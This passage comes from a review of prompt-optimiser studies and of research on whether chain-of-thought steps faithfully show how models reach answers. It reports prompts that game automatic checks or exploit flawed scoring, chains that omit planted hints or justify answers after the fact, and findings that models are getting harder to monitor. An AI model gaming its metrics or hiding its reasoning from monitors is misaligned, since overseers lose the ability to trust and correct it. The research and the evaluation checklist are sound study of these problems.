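| GEPA, HotpotQA | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |

Only one validation gain was larger than luck would typically produce, and it was the only one that lasted. The size of a gain is not enough to judge it, because the gain luck can produce depends on how many versions were compared and on how many questions. SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6.0 points, but SkillOpt had compared 20 versions on 50 questions, while GEPA had fully scored only three candidates on 100.

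With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 82.8% to 90.4%. On HotpotQA it found nothing better than the starting prompt and returned it unchanged. SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its HotpotQA validation questions but lost 3.2 points on the test. Different baselines may explain part of that reversal, because the search measured its gain against a version with a one-line skill, while the test compared the result with a prompt that had no skill.

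The researchers also read the answers behind DeepSeek's improvement on MATH-500. GEPA's prompt corrected 18 answers and made 4 others wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had originally used all 4,096 tokens without giving a readable answer. In the other six, it had given the right value in a form the scorer rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. The researchers found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. The gain was real under the benchmark's rules, but a higher token limit and a more tolerant scorer might have achieved much of it without a prompt search.

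### Gains that come from written steps

An optimiser can also improve a prompt by rediscovering chain-of-thought. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on a starting prompt that asked for a JSON object "and nothing else". The prompt also asked for citations, an answer of at most 20 words, and the word UNANSWERABLE if the text lacked the information. The optimisers received only the accuracy of the answers as feedback.

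Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main runs. They ran each optimiser three times, with at most 500 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 per run, and tested the winning prompts on 450 HotpotQA questions. They had removed the evidence needed to answer 150 of these. The table gives accuracy on the answerable questions and the share of all replies that contained no readable JSON. Replies could be at most 200 tokens long in the planned test and 1,024 in a later one.

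| | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Unreadable, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Accuracy, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Unreadable, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The winning prompts made the model reason before it wrote the JSON, even though nearly all of them still contained the original format instruction. With a 200-token limit, the reasoning often left no room for the answer. Raising the limit moved MIPROv2 from last to first among the three optimisers.

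On Han and Kim's planned measure, all three optimisers made the results worse. For example, the share of replies with valid citations fell by 11 to 42 percentage points. But an unreadable reply counted as breaking every content requirement, and unreadable replies accounted for 98% of the new citation failures. With 1,024 tokens, replies to the optimised prompts broke the requirements on citations, length and unanswerable questions at most half a percentage point more often than replies to the starting prompt.

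At the higher limit, 26% to 62% of the replies still put reasoning before the JSON. The scoring program searched for a JSON object anywhere in the reply, so these answers could count as correct, but software that accepts only JSON would have rejected them.

Han and Kim then repeated the searches, giving a score of zero to any reply that broke a requirement. With 200 tokens, the share of GEPA's replies that were strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, while accuracy fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. TextGrad's accuracy fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all its runs on HotpotQA, perhaps because replies to that prompt broke the format rule on 90% of questions, mostly by wrapping the JSON in code marks.

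They did not test reasoning without a search, for example by editing the starting prompt by hand to allow reasoning before the JSON and raising the token limit. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the optimisers contributed.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a similar outcome. GEPA wrote the opening words of the reply for two base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and both times it produced an explicit instruction to reason. Another search that used no correct answers found openings that scored higher, although GEPA ran only once per model.

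### Comparison with a plain chain-of-thought prompt

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, compared prompt optimisers with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks. GPT-4o averaged 71.3% with a zero-shot prompt and 82.9% with three worked examples that included the steps. Prompts from four optimisers, including the paper's own, raised the average to between 85.0% and 87.5%. The worked examples, which required no search, therefore achieved about 70% of the best optimiser's gain over the zero-shot prompt.

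The results varied widely by task. In recognising geometric shapes, the best optimiser reached 91.5%, compared with 67.6% for the worked examples. In working out whom a pronoun refers to, the worked examples reached 85.6% and beat every optimiser. GPT-5 wrote or revised the prompts in these searches, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge that this stronger model added to GPT-4o's instructions.

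The evidence that a search can do worse than a plain prompt is weaker. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 62.4% with the starting prompt, 68.0% with a plain step-by-step prompt, and 34.0% with prompts from GEPA. But Singh used a re-implementation of GEPA, with 30 training and 50 test questions from a specially assembled set of 82. Elsewhere, the paper gives the starting accuracy as about 33%, which would mean that GEPA did no damage. When MIPROv2 started from a step-by-step prompt, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 68.9%, a difference of about one question.

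*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared ten set-ups on six datasets, using GPT-4o-mini and 200 test questions per dataset. A prompt with no examples averaged 74.5%. When an optimiser revised this prompt based on the errors it produced, the average was between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many examples the optimiser could use. Prompts that included the five most similar solved questions from a pool of 300 averaged 78.3%. Where a single set-up came first, its lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant.

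That result doesn't show that the techniques are equally good, because a test with 200 questions can easily miss a difference of a few points, and the top two set-ups were sometimes versions of the same technique. The study is also weak evidence about chain-of-thought, because its base prompts asked for answers without explanation and the optimiser had instructions to keep the output format. On elementary mathematics, where written steps usually help most, the optimiser scored between 51.5% and 56.0%.

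### Answers copied into the prompt

An optimiser that reads training questions can copy their answers into the prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such copying explains the gains from optimisation. The agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The optimiser, GEPA, revised the agent's two prompts using 24 training and 24 validation questions. Language models judged the reports, giving zero for a wrong answer and otherwise up to 1 depending on the quality of the citations.

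The 500 test questions came from different topics, so copied answers could not help. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The validation gain had been more than twice as large, at 0.202. Two repeats of the search produced test gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

Nearly half the words in the winning prompts came from training questions and their answers and sources. To see whether this material caused the inflated validation gain, Lumer and colleagues tested the prompts on the same 24 training questions. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the share of correct answers did not rise. The validation gain was probably too high because the search picked the best of seven candidates using only 24 questions and inconsistent judges.

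They also removed the copied material and kept only the general rules, such as putting one claim with each citation and checking that the source supports it. On 100 test questions, this version gained 0.047 over the starting prompt, compared with 0.083 for the full searched prompt. The sample was too small to show that either the rules or the removed text helped on its own. The rules-only prompt may still be a useful baseline, because a person could have written those rules without a search.

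The form of the feedback also mattered. In a separate comparison on 120 questions, GEPA's prompts scored 0.075 above the starting prompt when the feedback described each aspect of citation quality, but 0.021 below it when the feedback was a single number. Each figure averages only two searches.

Copied material can also appear in prompts for programming tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA expanded a command-line agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195. The additions included lessons for individual tasks, with exact file paths and the text that the checking program looked for. These details could raise the score on those tasks but are unlikely to help with others.

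### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt may work on new questions but not on a new model. Marchenko and Somov found four optimised prompts that significantly helped Gemma 3 12B with the group of questions it had originally handled worst. They ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the starting prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma. None of the gains held on either model. On GPT-4o-mini, all four prompts did worse than the starting prompt, two of them significantly.

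Luck in the original search could explain why a gain disappears, but not why it becomes a significant loss. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the search had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes. Some optimised prompts do transfer, as those GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B did when GEPA's developers tried them on GPT-4.1 Mini. Because others don't, a prompt needs a new test each time the model changes.

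Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, also report that optimised prompts do not transfer reliably. They used a modified version of GEPA to write prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then tried them on three other models. On algebra problems that required proofs a computer could check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.0% with the optimised prompt and 52.8% with a hand-written chain-of-thought prompt. That difference is apparently a single question, because every score in the study is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each test had only 36 questions. The largest change favoured the optimised prompt, with which GPT-5.4-mini scored 61.1%, compared with 47.2% with the hand-written one.

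### Prompts that game the metric

A prompt can raise a score without making the answers more useful. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking. They looked for it on 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o did not always follow. In one case, a user asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. In others, it banned words that the user had not ruled out. These changes make a reply more likely to pass the automatic check, but they restrict it in ways the user never requested.

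A language model classified 86% of TextGrad's prompts as hacks, compared with 37% of those from PrefPO, the researchers' own optimiser. It also classified 13% of the original, unoptimised prompts as hacks, so the percentages are probably too high. People did not check these classifications. Asking for extra sentences is also a fairly mild form of gaming, since the reply still does what the user asked.

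Anyone who compares the old and new prompts can see this kind of gaming. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether more serious cases are also visible this way. They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned points for following it. In another, the model earned points for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user was someone who trusted AI.

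Prompts that often made the model exploit the flaw usually described the trick in plain language. When Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete that description, exploitation became less common and the answers improved by the standard the researchers actually cared about.

The exploits were simple, though, and all the tests used one task model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In most runs, the proposers were explicitly asked for exploits because they otherwise seemed to avoid suggesting them. A few prompts caused exploitation without stating it. A prompt also need not mention a fault that the task model already has. In an early version of the third task, the model was supposed to criticise its own work but rarely did under any prompt, so the optimised prompts did not have to discourage self-criticism. A reviewer therefore has to read some of the replies as well as the prompt.

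### A checklist

These checks cover the problems that the studies found:

1. Set aside test questions before the search starts. If several questions come from the same document or customer, put them all in the same set. Use the test set once, because choosing among prompts on it turns it into another validation set.
2. Write a plain chain-of-thought prompt that asks the model to reason and then answer in the required format. For a reasoning model, leave out the request to reason. Test this prompt alongside the starting prompt and the winner.
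3. Give all three prompts the same questions, effort setting, token limit and scoring program. Make the limit high enough for written steps, or use the limit that the finished service will have.
4. Count the replies that reach the limit, and those that the service's own software cannot read. Record all the tokens billed, since optimised prompts are often long.
5. Calculate the winner's gain over the plain prompt question by question, with its 95% interval.
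6. Read the answers that changed, and note whether the new prompt corrected the reasoning, the format or an unfinished reply.
7. Read the winning prompt. Delete copied answers, text aimed at the checking program and requirements that nobody asked for, then test the shorter version on validation questions before using the test set.
8. Repeat the comparison with new questions whenever the model changes.

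Suppose the imaginary online shop tests its prompt for judging returns on 200 new cases. The starting prompt gets 132 right, a plain chain-of-thought prompt gets 158, and the searched prompt gets 164. The searched prompt corrects 44 of the starting prompt's answers but gets 12 wrong that the starting prompt got right, a gain of 16 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 23). Against the plain prompt, it corrects 16 answers and gets 10 wrong that were right, a gain of 3 points (95% interval −2 to 8). The search clearly improved on the starting prompt, but the shop cannot yet tell whether it did better than one sentence asking for steps. If the two prompts keep disagreeing at the same rate, the shop will need about 550 cases to confirm a 3-point difference.

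## Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

Testing a prompt on new questions shows how often it leads to the right answer, but not how the model reached that answer. The written steps look like a record of that process, but before relying on them, a reader needs to check whether they are correct, whether the answer depends on them, and whether they include what caused it.

Suppose the online shop's model writes that an item came back 34 days after delivery, past the 30-day limit, and refuses a refund. An employee can check the dates against the order. To find out whether the decision depends on the written steps, someone has to change 34 to 24 in them and see whether the model still refuses. Neither check would show whether the model refuses more often when customers are rude. To test that, the shop has to resubmit rude customers' cases with polite messages and compare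 the decisions.

Researchers call steps faithful if they reflect what produced the answer. Faithful steps can still be wrong, since they may accurately show a mistake the model made. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways for steps to be unfaithful. Post-hoc reasoning justifies an answer the model had already reached, while a spurious chain reads well but has no real causal link to the question or the answer.

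### Faulty steps in fluent text

A right answer does not guarantee sound steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) examined solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics contest. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, tried one set of numbers for n = 2 and found that they failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct, but its written steps contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

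A model can also write wrong steps when it has the knowledge to get them right. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models on statements about medical treatment. In one example, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a dose of the diabetes drug metformin that is dangerous for such patients, and the statement predicts that the treatment will protect the kidneys. On separate questions about facts of this kind, the models averaged 91.8%. On the four main tasks they averaged 25%, and only 4% on those that required combining the drug, dose and diagnosis. Repeated answers to the same question mostly agreed, so sampling several chains would rarely have exposed the error. The benchmark had only ten examples per task, but the gap is very large.

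### Changing the steps and watching the answer

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing those steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long.

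In one experiment, researchers cut off each chain of thought after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four sentences did not change it.

In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the written steps and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find what share of the whole population own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the altered text, because it went on to calculate 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

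The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over all positions of the cut or mistake, and how much the full chain added to accuracy.

| Test | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Gain from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 1.0 point |
| MMLU | 12% | 21% | 3.8 points |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 points |
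| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | 4.4 points |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 7% | 15% | 2.7 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 11% | 2.3 points |
| ARC-Easy | 2% | 7% | 0.8 points |

The model depended most on its steps in algebra and hardly at all on easy science questions, 96% of which it could answer without them. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, because they corrected only slightly more answers than they made wrong.

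Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the steps carried hidden information. They had another model, which had not seen the question, reword the opening sentences of each chain. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording probably carried nothing important.

Larger models depended less on their written steps, since a model that can already answer a question needs them less. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, answers also changed less often with larger models and with easier sums.

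If the answer stays the same however the chain is changed, that does not prove the chain false, because the model might have done the same reasoning internally and described it accurately. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without a chain mostly when the model strongly favoured one option from the start, whereas unfaithful steps were more common when its initial preference was weak.

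How a prompt divides the work can also affect how much the answer depends on the written steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that inserting errors into the steps changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into smaller ones than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought.

### An audit of medical chains

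In medicine, it matters whether the answer depends on the written steps, because a doctor may read them to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) audited 14 models on four multiple-choice medical tests.

The researchers first edited the questions by changing the patient's age or sex, reversing how severe a condition was, or negating a finding such as a fever. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 open-weight models, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor anything in the chain of thought that referred to the edited detail.

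Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The evidence against the chains is that they often did not mention the new detail. A model could have considered it without writing it down, and not every explanation needs to state the patient's age. Still, the omission rate was almost the same, 74.3%, when a language model judged the chains by their meaning and not by a search for particular words.

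Xu and colleagues then deleted, altered or reordered steps in the chains. The typical effect on accuracy was about zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models could keep writing and the question was still in their context. They may have solved it again, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did on nearly half of the AIME problems after researchers removed its chain.

The researchers compared chain-of-thought with direct answers on nine of the open-weight models. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of direct answers. This is consistent with the small gains from written steps on other tests of knowledge, so the audit provides little evidence about chains that carry out a long calculation. Most of the models were also small, and the researchers had not saved the chains from the three commercial models.

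The audit calls these chains "decorative", meaning they do not cause the answer. To show they were unfaithful, the researchers would also have had to show that the chains misdescribe what did cause the answer.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the steps

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought includes the cause of an answer by supplying the cause themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the worked examples of a few-shot prompt. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers followed the bias, but its explanations gave other reasons and did not mention it.

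In an invented example of such a test, a prompt gives four solved multiple-choice questions and then asks which city is further north, (A) New York or (B) Rome. When the solved questions have mixed answers, the model writes that Rome lies at about 42 degrees north and New York at about 41, and chooses B. When all four answers are A, it writes that New York has colder winters and must therefore be further north, and chooses A. Only the pattern of answers has changed, so the pattern caused the switch. The second chain doesn't mention the pattern, so a reader who saw only that chain would blame faulty reasoning about climate.

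In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning models given a hint often left it out of their chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports similar omissions when the prompt contained a line such as "I think the answer is A."

A model may leave a hint out of its written steps without trying to deceive. Bürger and colleagues point out that no chain could list every influence on an answer, because that would require writing out the model's entire computation. A hint may also shift the probabilities of the next tokens without the model ever mentioning it. To show deception, an experimenter would need evidence that the model represented the hint as its reason and wrote something else in order to mislead. Whatever its cause, the omission is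 still a problem for a reader who wants to know why the model answered as it did.

The comparison also cannot show which individual answers the hint changed. Suppose that a model chooses option C in 500 of 1,000 runs with a hint and in 400 without it. The hint then accounts for at least

(500 − 400) / 500 = 20%

of the C answers, assuming that it did not displace other reasons for choosing C. If only 5% of the chains behind those 500 answers cite the hint as a reason, some must have left it out. No one can tell from these figures whether a particular chain is among them.

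### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful steps in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the order reversed. One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina.

When asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that the comparison made little sense for places on different continents, and again answered no, this time incorrectly. It answered no in 99% of 200 attempts at the first question and 63% of 200 attempts at the second. Each chain of thought looks plausible on its own,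 but a model that consistently applied either argument would not produce this pattern.

The study covered 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
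| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did much better. The test detects only one kind of contradiction and misses any bias that affects both versions of a question equally, so the rates are not estimates of how many chains are unfaithful.

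Rewording a question may also lead the model to recall different facts, which could explain some of the unfaithfulness. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the chains cited inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but made the same argument. Differences in recall cannot explain the median of 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The researchers could also partly predict the lean towards yes or no from the model's internal activations before it had written any steps.

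### When the model cannot answer without the steps

Emmons and colleagues replied in 2025 that the known failures came from tasks the model could do without a chain of thought. In such cases, the chain may only justify an answer the model has already computed. If the model cannot do a task without writing out steps, the intermediate results have to appear in the text, where a reader can find them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises their finding as showing that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. This agrees with the view that written steps store results the model's layers cannot carry forward.

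Bürger and colleagues tested the argument on hard classification problems. In one, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. They then removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 chains for each version of the case.

By the same calculation as in the hint example, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never gave either fact as a reason. Some included these facts in a list of the patient's details, but the researchers did not count those mentions.

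The patient's sex might have affected the answer separately at the end, even if the model needed the chain for another part of the diagnosis. To check, the researchers took chains written without the fact and cut them off where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the question while keeping the chain fixed. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. The fact therefore influenced the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote in the chain, even though the chain did not mention the fact.

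These results narrow the claim of Emmons and colleagues but do not overturn it. A fact can slightly influence many steps without having a step of its own. Bürger and colleagues still expect chains to become informative when a model has to devote many consecutive tokens to what a reader is looking for. They studied harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, and a model could get a perfect score on their measure by calling every fact important.

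### What has changed by late 2026

Developers and safety researchers now focus mainly on monitorability, or how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from evidence such as its chain of thought. An observer may catch misconduct from an incomplete chain, or miss it in a faithful one. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that a monitor can fail because the reasoning is too difficult for it to judge.

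OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined models' ability to solve problems without written steps and their ability to control what the steps contain, either of which could make chains of thought less informative. Better base models and some changes in architecture increased unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written steps. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

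The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. The range of tasks that require a model to write out its steps is therefore shrinking.

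*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, which says that the model's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

### Short drafts and instructions about style

A short draft can make errors of interpretation harder to spot because it leaves out the words that connect a calculation to the question. Suppose the shop's model writes "12 March + 30 = 11 April; returned 15 April; late". An employee can quickly confirm the arithmetic but cannot tell whether 12 March is the order date or the delivery date. A full sentence would probably have made this clear.

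OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* and the paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, compared models at different levels of reasoning effort and found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Training a model to be brief has had mixed effects. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a model whose chains became less monitorable after training compressed them. Further training that rewarded informative chains reversed some of the loss. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training for brevity does not always reduce either property. It measured faithfulness by whether reading a chain helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question.

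These studies changed the training or the effort level rather than the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of asking for five-word steps. A team that needs readable steps can test its own prompt by giving reviewers chains with known errors, both in full and as short drafts, and counting how many errors they find in each version.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that reasoning models were poor at following instructions on how to write their hidden chains of thought. The company considered this reassuring, because a model that cannot control its chain cannot easily hide things in it. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

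A model that obeys instructions about how to write its steps does not necessarily conceal more. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared how well 12 models obeyed such instructions with how well their reasoning could be monitored, and found that the relationship varied with the instruction and the test. But an instruction to omit a topic from the steps removes information, so a prompt should not include one if somebody will rely on the steps to find out whether that topic affected the answer.

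### What a user may infer from a chain

The reasoning a user sees may not be the model's original chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed providers' documentation in May 2026, notes that OpenAI shows customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic's service could return full or summarised reasoning, and left it out by default for some models. Summarising may introduce gaps that were not in the original chain, or make muddled reasoning look orderly.

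If a visible step is wrong, the user has good reason to distrust the answer and knows where to start checking. Finding no errors is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

Steps that a user can verify support the answer however the model arrived at it. When a shop uses a model to work out an invoice, an employee can compare each figure with the order and the shop's rules. If every step is right, the total is right, even if the model had worked it out before writing the steps.

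A decision that rests on judgement can't be checked this way, and a factor can influence it without appearing in the steps. Asking both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" can expose a contradiction. For other suspected influences, the user can change one detail and compare the outcomes. Suppose the shop writes a polite and a rude version of each of 500 borderline refund requests. The model approves 40 requests only in the polite version and 10 only in the rude one, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 8.7). The shop then knows that tone affects its refunds, even if none of the 1,000 chains mentions it.
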